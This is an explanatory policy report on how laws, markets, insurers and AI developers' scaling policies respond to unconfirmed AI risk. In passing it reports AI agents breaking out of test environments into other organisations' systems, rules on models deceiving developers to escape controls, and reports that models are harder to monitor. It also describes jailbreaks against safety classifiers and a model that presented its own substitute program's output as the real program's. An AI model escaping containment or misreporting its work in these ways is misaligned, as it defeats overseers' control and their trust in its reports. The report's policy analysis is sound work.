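The EU's AI Act has several triggers, and those for more severe responses require stronger evidence. The first is the amount of computation used in training, so it applies even if nobody suspects that the model is dangerous. If a developer uses more than 10^25 operations to train a general-purpose model, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", meaning roughly a risk large enough to affect the whole EU market. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. It can argue that its model is an exception, but it has to supply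 the evidence.

The Commission can then demand documents. It must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, but it does not need to suspect a breach.

The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The panel must give its facts and reasons, but it doesn't have to show that the risk is probable. The alert lets the Commission use its powers to investigate. The Commission can test the model through the developer's systems or with access to the source code, either because the documents were inadequate or to investigate a systemic risk.

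If that testing raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it. This standard falls short of proof that harm will follow. The Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. The Act sets no separate standard of evidence for these steps and requires only that they be necessary and appropriate, though a court would probably expect firm grounds for anything so drastic. Fines require a deliberate or negligent breach of the rules, regardless of how dangerous the model is.

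This arrangement is sensible on paper, because the less burdensome steps need little evidence and each one produces some of the evidence for the next, but it has been slow to start. The duties took effect in August 2025, while the Commission did not get its full powers until 2 August 2026. The Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts in the meantime (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*). It appointed the panel only in June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*), so for about ten of those twelve months no panel was in place to raise an alert.

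### Incident reports in California and New York

A year to the day after the veto, Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53. It covers models above the same threshold of 10^26 operations but does not forbid anyone to release them. Large developers must publish their safety plans and regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The law also protects employees who speak up when they have "reasonable cause to believe" that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. This threshold is fairly low, so employees can report a danger before anyone has been hurt.

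The duty to report incidents is much harder to trigger. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, set a lower threshold for reporting, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December only after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it to follow California's model.

| Law | What a developer must report | Time limit | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | An incident that leads to death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, to lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or to a breach of fundamental-rights law | Without undue delay | Enforceable since August |
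| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since January |
| New York, as first passed | Critical harm, or an event such as a model acting without a user's request that gives "demonstrable evidence" of a higher risk of it | 72 hours from learning of the incident, or of facts that support a reasonable belief in it | Rewritten before taking effect |
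| New York, as signed | Incidents much like those in California | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred, according to the governor's office | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Three of the four kinds of incident in California's law require that someone has been hurt or a catastrophe has begun. Only the deception clause covers a near miss, and it does not apply if the developer was running a test designed to provoke the deception. New York's first version covered near misses more broadly. Its reporting deadline also ran from "reasonable belief" that an incident had happened, so a company could not delay its report by continuing to investigate, as it could if the deadline ran from its own determination.

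A federal law may supersede both states' laws. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 two House members, one from each party, had a draft of a national AI bill, and that OpenAI proposed a federal framework based on recent and pending state laws.

### Agents outside their test environments

Events in the summer of 2026 tested all these triggers. On 31 July, ten days after OpenAI acknowledged the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic said its own models had entered three other organisations' systems during tests, according to 黃 (2026), in *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家*. By the end of September, Anthropic had reported a fourth case and Meta had disclosed a testing incident, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

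California's law probably did not require a report of any of this. There were no known deaths or injuries, and the damage seems to have been far below the $1 billion that SB 53 counts as catastrophic. A report would have been due only if a model had deceived its developer in the way the law describes. New York's original wording fits much better, because no user requested the attack on another company, and the attack is evidence of what a stronger model might do. Under the EU's Act, lawyers could argue about whether a break-in is serious harm to property. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, is clearer. Signatories agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days.

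The companies disclosed the incidents anyway, so regulators did not depend on these triggers to learn of them, but regulators knew only what the companies had chosen to publish. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers twelve days after OpenAI's announcement, with an evaluation unit of 36 people, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* records that detailed rules on how the Commission could inspect models and run cases that might end in fines came into force on 10 August.

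The Commission had sent its first formal questions by 9 October, when its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, described them to the scientific panel. Among other things, it asked companies whether they ran their models in environments the models could not escape (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). This was up to eleven weeks after OpenAI's announcement and nearly ten after the Commission's powers began. The Commission needed no suspicion to ask for documents, and by then it had a public admission, so the standard of evidence cannot explain the delay. The Commission spent part of the time reviewing documents the companies had volunteered. A small staff and new procedures probably account for some of the rest.

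The panel held a special meeting the same day to discuss the loss of control of models. It then helped write a second set of questions, about every instance in which a model had broken containment, any effects in the EU, and what the companies had changed since. The European Commission mentions no formal alert from the panel, and it did not need one to ask these questions. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked about reports that the newest models were becoming harder to monitor. Its power to request information allowed it to ask about this unconfirmed danger without first showing that the reports were true.

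The companies' second replies arrived on 24 November. The next day a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, declined to say how many incidents they had listed, 黃 reported. According to Stanciuc, the decision on formal investigations could slip to January. By early December, more than four months after OpenAI's announcement, the Commission had not found either company in breach.

The remaining doubt is mainly about the law, and more evidence about the attacks would not settle whether the Act covers them. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, thinks this exemption clearly covers what happened. A Commission official replied that the Act applies once a model has escaped from its test and affected the EU market, and that Hugging Face has customers in the EU. The Commission might also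 treat the break-ins as evidence that the companies had assessed their risks badly, which would make the exemption less useful to them. If Scannell is right, the most demanding part of European AI law does not apply when companies first learn what their strongest models can do.

Three campaign groups, with two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, have urged EU leaders to use the full range of enforcement measures, up to fines and removal from the market. In their letter, which Uuk summarises, they also point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They ask for the means to check those declarations, including how much computing power a company has used. Without such checks, a developer could understate its computing power and no further steps would follow.

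### The White House Accord

The American federal government responded to the same incidents with an agreement that created no legal requirements. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now prefers to AI. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Basu described it as formalising the industry's self-regulation.

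The accord, most of whose text appears in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), calls for four measures at each company. The company must monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure that they do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways. An internal team must check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor must check it as well. A committee of independent directors must receive reports from all of them and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

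The accord's four checks run continuously, so a company cannot put them off until there is proof of danger. In that respect they require less evidence than any of the laws. But no clause names suspicion as a trigger for further action. The only trigger is an "issue", which the accord doesn't define, so a cautious auditor could count an ambiguous test result as an issue and a company in a hurry could decide that it wasn't one. The published text doesn't require the company to tell the government about an issue, delay a release while it investigates, or act by a certain date.

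The committee of directors may be the most useful part of the accord. If OpenAI's executives did dismiss warnings from their own staff, a second route to the board could have helped, as long as the people writing the reports could include weak signals as well as established faults. The accord lets each company decide whether to allow that. It also mentions that governments might later turn the commitments into law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

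The federal government's other main measure is also voluntary. An executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 set up a review of the most capable models before their release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The review could give officials evidence about a model while there was still time to use it. But developers can decline, and one that privately suspected a danger would have the most to lose by taking part.

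## How markets price a risk that is not yet confirmed

Investors can act without waiting for proof, and those who act early can profit if they are right. In theory, then, a price should move as soon as a credible rumour appears. Suppose a share costs $100, and a rumour gives investors reason to believe in a 10% chance of a danger that would halve its value. The share is now worth $95 on average, so the price should fall by 5%.

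If someone then confirms the danger, the price should fall from $95 to $50, a drop of 47%, and if someone refutes it, the price should return to $100. A crash after an official announcement therefore does not prove that investors had ignored the rumour. They may have already lowered the price by the correct small amount without anyone noticing, because many prices move by several per cent in an ordinary week.

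### Bitcoin and the encryption alarm

Bitcoin owners spend their coins by signing transactions with private keys, and the signatures rely on elliptic-curve cryptography. Anyone who worked out an owner's private key could steal the coins. The encryption alarm of late 2026 is therefore a good test of how quickly investors respond to an unconfirmed risk.

The market showed no visible response at first. Bitcoin was trading at about $59,000 during the weekend when Elon Musk repeated the rumour about RSA-2048. It rose to $61,243 on 1 December, the day after Anthropic published its lattice papers (Berkowitz, 2026, *Crypto collapse wipes out $200 billion in a day*). Investors had some reason to stay calm, because bitcoin's signatures use neither RSA nor lattices. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said that Anthropic's result did not break bitcoin (Tangermann, 2026, *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks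 Fears of Crypto Apocalypse*).

Still, a company that could break RSA might also be able to break elliptic curves. Suppose an investor thought the RSA rumour was 5% likely to be true and that, if it was, bitcoin had a 40% chance of losing half its value. The price should then have fallen by 1%. Technology shares were rallying at the time, and the Nasdaq gained 1.4% on 30 November, according to Salina Post's *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026). A similar rise in bitcoin could easily have hidden a 1% fall.

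The large falls came after the government's warning of 2 December. The next day bitcoin fell by about 13%, trading as low as $50,926 (Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning*, 2026). Early on 5 December it reached $40,907, about half its level of 4 November (Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022*). Anthropic and OpenAI issued their joint statement later that day, and by Monday 7 December bitcoin was back above $48,000 (International Business Times' *Bitcoin Plunged as AI Threat Sparked Crypto Sell-Off*, 2026). The statement may have helped, but the price had begun to recover before it appeared. Bitcoin had also fallen despite US agencies saying on 2 December that there was no immediate and widespread threat.

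Cybersecurity shares, by contrast, rose. *Michael Burry Said He'd Short Palo Alto* (Moadel, 2026) reports that on 3 December Palo Alto Networks gained 16%, and CrowdStrike and Cloudflare 15%. Palo Alto and CrowdStrike had fallen after the Mythos leak in March because investors feared that AI would take over their work. In December investors probably expected customers to need help replacing their encryption. A share price follows a company's expected profits, so it can rise because the public is in more danger.

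Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it published the lattice papers. Other AI shares also rose that day, and Anthropic's chief executive said the company was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security. The rise therefore does not by itself show that investors were rewarding the company for its discoveries.

### Separating the causes

The warning probably started bitcoin's fall on 3 December. Late that day, bitcoin was down 11.8%, while the S&P 500 index of large American companies was flat and chip makers' shares were up 3.4%, according to *Bitcoin −11.8% in bitcoin* (2026), an analysis from the little-known financial site Causa Markets. A general retreat from technology or from risk would have hurt those shares too. Interest rate rises tend to hurt bitcoin, and traders expected one from the US central bank the following week, but the yield on ten-year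 government bonds did not change that day. BNN Bloomberg's *Bitcoin slides towards US$50,000* (2026) reported that investors were also moving money into assets they considered safe from quantum computers.

Forced selling deepened the fall because many cryptocurrency traders borrow to invest. A trader who puts up $10,000 and borrows $40,000 can buy $50,000 of bitcoin, but a 13% fall then costs $6,500, most of the trader's own money. The exchange sells the coins automatically before the losses reach the borrowed money, even if the trader has no opinion about cryptography. The sale pushes the price down further and can trigger more forced sales. Inquisitr reports more than $2.2 billion of forced cryptocurrency sales in the 24 hours to Thursday morning.

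For this reason, the 13% fall can't tell us how likely investors thought an attack was. Even without forced selling, it would show only the rise in that probability multiplied by the expected loss. For example, a 12% fall fits a 12-point rise in the chance that bitcoin becomes worthless, or a 24-point rise in the chance that it loses half its value. The loss depends on how quickly the network could change its signatures. Gautam Chhugani, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, described the price as a "prediction market" on whether bitcoin's developers would upgrade it in time. Bitcoin has no central management to order a change, and its last upgrade took three years. An investor could therefore have sold because they doubted the upgrade, even if they didn't think an attack was close.

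Bitcoin's crash on Friday 4 December is harder to explain. That afternoon Martin Shkreli, a former drug company executive convicted of securities fraud, posted a rumour that OpenAI had proved "P = BQP". This would mean ordinary computers can efficiently do anything a quantum computer can, including breaking elliptic curve cryptography. Three quantum computing companies each lost more than 10% of their value, because the proof would have made their machines much less useful. At about 5:30 pm in New York, bitcoin fell about 10% in half an hour.

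OpenAI denied the rumour that evening, but bitcoin kept falling. Some investors may not have seen or believed the denial, and others may have been worried about the real weaknesses, which the companies had not yet described. More than 500,000 traders also had positions forcibly closed during the sell-off, according to Berkowitz. The price record cannot show how much each factor contributed, but the quantum shares show that a rumour without evidence can move prices within hours. Investors had also just heard from the government that AI companies had found real weaknesses, so they had more reason to take the rumour seriously than a month before.

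More than half of bitcoin's fall since 4 November had happened before the warning took effect. Technology shares had dropped sharply early in the month because investors doubted that AI would earn enough, worried about interest rates and expected the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections to bring tougher rules. That sell-off forced $1.05 billion of bitcoin sales (International Business Times UK, 2026, *Bitcoin Suffers $1B Liquidation Shock*). Bitcoin had already been falling since a $6.3 billion breach at the exchange Binance in October (Cabral, 2026, *Bitcoin nears three-year low as AI encryption fears grow*). Investors also took a record $6.2 billion out of bitcoin funds in November (EconoTimes, 2026, *Bitcoin Falls as Quantum-Security Concerns Meet Leverage and Liquidity Strain*). Rumours about encryption circulated from mid-November and may have added to the withdrawals, but they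 cannot fully explain why the price halved.

### The stock market in early 2020

For comparison, the coronavirus pandemic was a danger that turned out to be real and affected almost every company. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020. The S&P 500 fell by about 3% in the second half of that month. If investors thought a pandemic would cut the index by a third, this fall fits a belief that a pandemic had about a 9% chance of happening, which was a reasonable response to an uncertain threat.

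But the index then rose by about 5% and closed at a record on 19 February. By then China had reported more than 70,000 cases, and the virus had reached about two dozen other countries. After Italy found a large outbreak that weekend, the index lost more than 11% the following week. On 23 March it was 34% below its peak.

Investors had some grounds for optimism in February. China was reporting fewer new cases each day, and governments had contained a related virus, SARS, in 2003. Individual share prices had also moved more than the index. The economists Stefano Ramelli and Alexander Wagner found that American companies with close ties to China were already doing worse than others in January. Many investors had noticed the virus but treated it as a problem for trade with China. Even so, the record high is difficult to justify, because a pandemic had become more likely since December.

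Anyone who foresaw the pandemic still needed good timing to profit from it. After enormous support from governments and central banks, the S&P 500 was back at a record by August 2020. An investor who sold in January and waited for the pandemic to end before buying back would have missed the recovery.

### Why betting early is costly

Investors usually cannot verify a claim about an unreleased AI model, so they have to guess how much the source knows. A price can reflect private knowledge only if someone who has it trades or tells someone who trades, and the people who know may be unable to do either. The people the companies had told about the cryptographic weaknesses were sworn to secrecy, and trading on confidential information can be illegal.

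An investor who is right may also run out of money or patience. Suppose a contract costs $5 a year and pays $50 if someone confirms a danger during that year. If the chance of confirmation is 20% each year, the buyer makes an average profit of $5 a year, but has about a one in three chance of receiving nothing in five years and losing $25. A fund manager with that record may have no clients left. In 1997, the economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny pointed out that clients may withdraw their money just when a correct bet looks worst and offers the most profit.

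In 2005 Michael Burry, an American fund manager, began buying contracts that would pay out if risky mortgage bonds failed. He had to keep paying for them for about two years, and he restricted withdrawals when clients wanted their money back. The bonds failed and he made a fortune, but a manager with less control over clients' money might have had to give up in 2006. Until a risk is confirmed, it can be hard to tell an early bet from a wrong one. In December 2026, for example, Burry said he would bet against Palo Alto Networks, shortly before its shares jumped.

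Bets on the worst disasters may also be impossible to collect on. If AI kills everyone, an investor who predicted it gains nothing. In a lesser catastrophe, the exchange might close or the other side of the bet might go bankrupt. An investor could still profit if others became frightened before the disaster, but that is a bet on their fear rather than on the danger. Share prices are therefore a poor guide to the chance of extinction, and a calm market is only weak evidence that the chance is low.

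### What interest rates might reveal

Transformative AI means AI that would either speed up economic growth enormously or threaten human survival. People who expect it can act on that belief by saving less and spending more now, without finding anyone to bet against. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that this makes interest rates a better guide than share prices to whether investors expect transformative AI.

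Their argument concerns real interest rates, which are interest rates after subtracting expected inflation. A standard approximation is

r = ρ + m + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, m is the yearly chance that everyone dies, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ is how strongly people prefer to keep consumption steady from year to year. If impatience is 1%, expected growth is 2%, γ is 1 and there is no risk of extinction, the real interest rate is 3%. It rises to 11% if people expect AI to raise growth to 10%, because they have less reason to save when they expect to be rich. It also rises to 11% if expected growth stays at 2% but the yearly risk of extinction is 8%, since people who may not live to spend their savings have less reason to save.

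Expecting transformative AI pushes real interest rates up, whether people expect it to go well or badly. Because long-term real rates were low in early 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within about 30 years. They supported the theory with data from many countries, in which higher expected growth went with higher real rates. Some earlier studies of historical growth had found only a weak link between growth and real rates.

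The method is better at detecting strong expectations than small risks. A 1% yearly chance of extinction adds only one percentage point to the rate, and ordinary economic news can move rates by that much. A 10% yearly chance, like Paul Christiano's estimate of the takeover risk for the coming year, would add about ten points if people thought a takeover would kill them. Ten-year US government bonds were yielding about 5% in December 2026, before subtracting inflation, so most of the money in the bond market clearly does not reflect that belief. How reassuring this is depends on how much bond investors know about AI.

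The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked at changes in US bond yields, instead of their level, around the releases of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks, on ordinary government bonds, inflation-protected ones and corporate bonds. They should have risen if each release had made transformative AI seem more likely. In a model much like the one above, the falls imply that investors came to expect slower growth in consumption, or thought extreme outcomes such as extinction or extraordinary abundance less likely. Greater uncertainty about growth could also lower yields, because people save more when they are unsure of the future, but Andrews and Farboodi found that it did not seem to explain the result.

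The two studies conflict only if the releases made transformative AI seem more likely. Investors may have expected better models and been disappointed, or been relieved to find that the new models were not dangerous. In either case, yields would fall, as Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's theory predicts. The theory may also be incomplete. For example, workers who fear that AI will take their jobs may save more, which would push rates down. There were also few major releases in those two years, and inflation news was moving yields at the same time.

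Later models account for who would own the gains. Caleb Maresca (2025) assumes that households' wealth when transformative AI arrives determines how much AI labour they control. Households then compete to build up wealth beforehand, yet one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16% in his main scenarios, compared with about 3% without the competition. Andrew Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve, has suggested that AI shares may be expensive partly because they would do well in a future that was terrible for most investors. If so, high AI share prices may reflect some fear of AI as well as hope.

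Interest rates have risen since 2023, when ten-year US government bonds yielded about 3.5%. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's theory predicts a rise if expectations of transformative AI are growing. But oil was expensive in late 2026, investors expected the central bank to raise rates again, and AI companies were borrowing heavily to build data centres. Such borrowing can raise rates even if nobody expects AI to transform the economy or kill anyone.

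### Insurers who did not wait

Insurers have responded to AI risk sooner than most investors, and before facing a wave of large AI claims. A liability policy pays when a customer harms someone else, and older policies often do not mention AI, so an insurer may have to cover harm it never considered. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI liabilities. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. Since January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional clauses excluding harm from generative AI.

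Insurers worry most about many claims arriving together. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, and each has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm in a year. If the accidents are independent, the insurer pays about $10 million in a typical year and very rarely more than $20 million. But if all the customers use the same AI model and one fault would affect them all, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average yearly payout is the same, but the $1 billion year could bankrupt the insurer.

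Excluding AI also costs an insurer little. The insurer gives up some premiums but can restore the cover at the next renewal, usually within a year. Waiting to exclude a risk can be expensive if the policy's wording is unclear. In 2017 the NotPetya cyberattack, which Western governments blamed on Russia, cost the drug company Merck about $1.4 billion. Merck's insurers refused to pay, citing clauses that excluded acts of war, but courts in New Jersey ruled that those clauses did not apply to the attack. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, later required its members to exclude some state-backed attacks from cyber policies.

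Nuclear power is an older example of insurers limiting their exposure before a disaster. In the 1950s American insurers would provide only $60 million of liability cover for an accident at a nuclear power plant, because they had no history of accidents to calculate a price from. Congress responded in 1957, without requiring proof that a plant would fail, by promising up to $500 million of public money on top of the private cover so that companies would build the plants.

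An insurer may exclude AI losses only because it cannot work out a price, even if it does not think harm is likely. Some insurers do sell cover for AI, including Munich Re, which has insured companies against the failure of AI products since 2018. An exclusion leaves the loss with the customer without making the AI any safer. The customer may respond by demanding a safer product or may go uninsured. The insurer then has less reason to inspect the customer's systems and collects no claims data, which could have helped others judge the danger.

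## If-then commitments and the difficulty of showing that a threshold is crossed

Unlike an insurer, a company building a risky AI model cannot exclude a risk it does not understand. Several developers have instead decided in advance what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. An **if-then commitment** is a promise or rule that stated safeguards must be in place if an AI system shows a stated capability, called the **tripwire**.

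### A model that could replace an expert

Holden Karnofsky, who discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president, helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023. His *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) works through an example about weapons. Few people know how to make a chemical or biological weapon, and even fewer of them want to. But an expert might be able to guide a beginner remotely by answering questions and looking at photographs. If an AI model could do the same, anyone with access to it could get that guidance.

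Karnofsky's tripwire is a model that would give a beginner a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The beginner has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. A developer whose model can do this may offer it only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting that help. The developer must also keep terrorists from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who has them can undo its training to refuse. A developer that can't meet both conditions should not release the model or even store it. Karnofsky thinks this probably means, in practice, pausing development when a model gets close to the tripwire.

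Nobody can test for this tripwire directly. The ideal experiment would give some beginners the model and others only a search engine, then ask both groups to make and release a weapon. Researchers could substitute a harmless microbe that is just as hard to work with, but such a trial is slow and expensive. They could also have a human expert stand in for the model in an online chat, see where beginners need the most help, and turn the transcripts into quick automated tests. Most tests that companies were running in 2024 were simpler still, such as questions about biology. A model that fails these tests is probably far from replacing an expert, but passing them doesn't show that it is close.

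### Why decide in advance

People who disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive can still agree on an if-then commitment, because it requires safeguards only once tests find a dangerous capability. Even those who think that will never happen give up little beyond the time and money spent on testing. A published commitment should also make managers less afraid of being blamed for delaying a launch, since they can point to the policy.

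An if-then commitment can change how a company prepares long before any model reaches the tripwire. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) describes this effect. Chris Painter is the policy director of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and has advised many developers on these policies. He says that without a commitment, executives may see security as good for public relations but unrelated to the product. With one, they realise that poor security could one day hold up their next model, so they hire for it sooner. This also makes it easier to act when a model reaches the tripwire, because the safeguards are closer to ready.

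### Proof of danger or proof of safety

Someone still has to declare that a model has reached the threshold, and the evidence can be misleading. A model may seem harmless in tests but be much more capable with different prompts, more tools or extra training. It may also seem dangerous because it has memorised the answers to similar problems.

The companies' early thresholds were also vague. OpenAI's, for example, referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" in creating a threat. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), Karnofsky points out that such wording was adequate while models failed easy tests, because they were below the threshold under almost any interpretation. Once models pass those tests, whether they have crossed the threshold depends heavily on how it is interpreted.

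Harder tests may help only briefly. METR designed a set of AI research tasks to occupy a skilled person for eight hours. According to Painter, models already did about as well on them as people do in their first two hours. He expected it to become steadily harder to argue that a model is safe because it lacks an ability.

When test results are unclear, the rule a developer follows determines when safeguards start. A rule that requires proof of danger lets the developer delay them until tests show that the capability is present, whereas a **rule-out standard** requires them unless the developer can show that it is absent. Suppose a company thinks there is a 2% chance that its current model has reached the tripwire, and that the chance will be 15%, 50% and 95% for the next three. If proof means 90% confidence and ruling out means getting the chance below 5%, the rule-out standard requires safeguards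 from the second of these four models, and the proof rule only from the fourth. If safeguards are worthwhile once the chance exceeds 1%, even the rule-out standard starts them one model too late.

The two rules also give companies different reasons to test. If safeguards are required only after danger is proven, a company that tests little will find little evidence of danger and can continue without them. Under a rule-out standard, the same company would have to apply the safeguards until better tests ruled out the danger, but it might be tempted to treat a weak test as good enough.

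To limit that temptation, Karnofsky suggests naming in advance the hardest test that developers could feasibly run, such as having the model guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a weapon. If the model passed, nobody would have a practical way left to show that it lacked the dangerous ability, so the developer should arguably assume there is a strong chance the model has it. Nobody can rule out a capability completely, so a workable standard has to include an acceptable level of doubt.

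### Claude Opus 4

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. By 2025, a model needed Level 3 safeguards if it could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Claude Sonnet 3.7, released that February, was well below this threshold but had improved on some weapons-related tasks. Anthropic therefore decided to put Level 3 safeguards on its next most advanced model, even if the company had not yet shown that they were necessary. That model, Claude Opus 4, was released in May. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on several such tasks, including some about acquiring viruses. Some outside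 testers reported that its behavior was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried.

These results did not show that a beginner could make a weapon with the model's help. Anthropic said it had not determined whether the model needed Level 3 safeguards but "could not rule out the need" for them. It applied them to Opus 4 but released Claude Sonnet 4, which came out at the same time and had improved less, under Level 2.

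The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read users' requests and the main model's answers in real time and block a narrow range of material about biological weapons. Anthropic was most worried about universal jailbreaks, ways of phrasing requests that reliably defeat a model's defences, because someone making a weapon would need help over a long period and a trick that worked once would be much less useful. The company also paid outsiders to report jailbreaks and let vetted customers apply for exemptions.

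Anthropic added more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. One limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. The weights are very large files, so a thief would need a long time to copy them and might be caught. Another control requires a second person to approve any employee's access to the weights.

Anthropic expected the classifiers to block some legitimate requests and use moderately more computing power. It was still evaluating the model and kept the right to remove the safeguards if they proved unnecessary. The precaution therefore had fairly small drawbacks and was easy to undo, which helps explain why doubt was enough for Anthropic to adopt it.

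About a week before the launch, Anthropic narrowed the range of threats that Level 3 security had to protect against. According to Anthropic, the standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic called this a minor revision. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company was correcting an unrealistic requirement or relaxing one it was about to miss.

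### ChatGPT Agent

Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which could browse the web and run code for its users. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its equivalent of Anthropic's policy, a model is "High" capability in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The test results were mixed, and the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says that OpenAI did not have definitive evidence that ChatGPT Agent could do this but would treat it as High anyway.

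| Test | Result for ChatGPT Agent | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 350 questions on solving problems in virology experiments | No better than earlier models | Above the human average of 40% |
| 108 questions on correcting laboratory procedures | Best of the models tested | Below the median expert's 42% |
| Questions on know-how that is rarely written down | Above 63%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile | Below the 80% that experts reached by consensus |
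| 10 very hard questions that require searching the literature | 4 correct | OpenAI's o3 averaged 1.5 |

OpenAI also had seven biosafety and biosecurity specialists spend three to five hours each with a version of the model that did not refuse dangerous requests. They thought it could cut days of research to minutes, especially for graduate students and scientists from other fields. But some of its mistakes could have set a fairly experienced person back by months, and a beginner would still have needed laboratory skills. In a separate outside test, the model failed to run a protein design program, wrote its own substitute and presented the output as the real program's.

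OpenAI justified its decision on the grounds that its earlier models had already been close to the threshold and that several small improvements could together carry a model across it. A company that compares each model only with the last one may never see an increase large enough to act on, even as its models approach or cross the threshold.

The new safeguards included training the model to refuse requests that might help someone make a biological weapon, and sending suspicious requests to experts for review, according to Fortune (2025). An OpenAI researcher said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without such measures. In August, OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same way, again without definitive evidence that the model had crossed the threshold.

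*Risky Business*, by the biosecurity organisation NTI, praised OpenAI's decision to act without definitive evidence as an example for other developers. The commentary *ChatGPT Agent* was more critical. It noted that OpenAI had not said whether it had put in place the security controls required for a High model, and considered the requirement so vague that outsiders could not disprove a claim to have met it. Both assessments are reasonable, since the classification was cautious but the public had little way of checking what OpenAI did as a result.

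### Anthropic rewrites its policy

Biological safeguards were ready when the companies needed them, but safeguards for AI that can do AI research are much less developed. Painter said in 2025 that some might not yet be technically possible. He considers the ability to do AI research especially important because, once AI systems can improve AI, it becomes hard to be confident about what the next model can't do.

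Anthropic's policy had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to identify the most pressing risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but wrote that ruling out that possibility was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, and so did much of what the policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

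Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy. In the original version, the company had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still committed "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

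Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends that developers of models past a threshold make a strong argument that those models will not significantly raise the risk of catastrophe. This is close to a rule-out standard, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting the recommendation unilaterally. For weapons that beginners could make, the company keeps its Level 3 safeguards and expects to keep meeting the recommendation. For automated research, it lists planned measures but does not guarantee safety.

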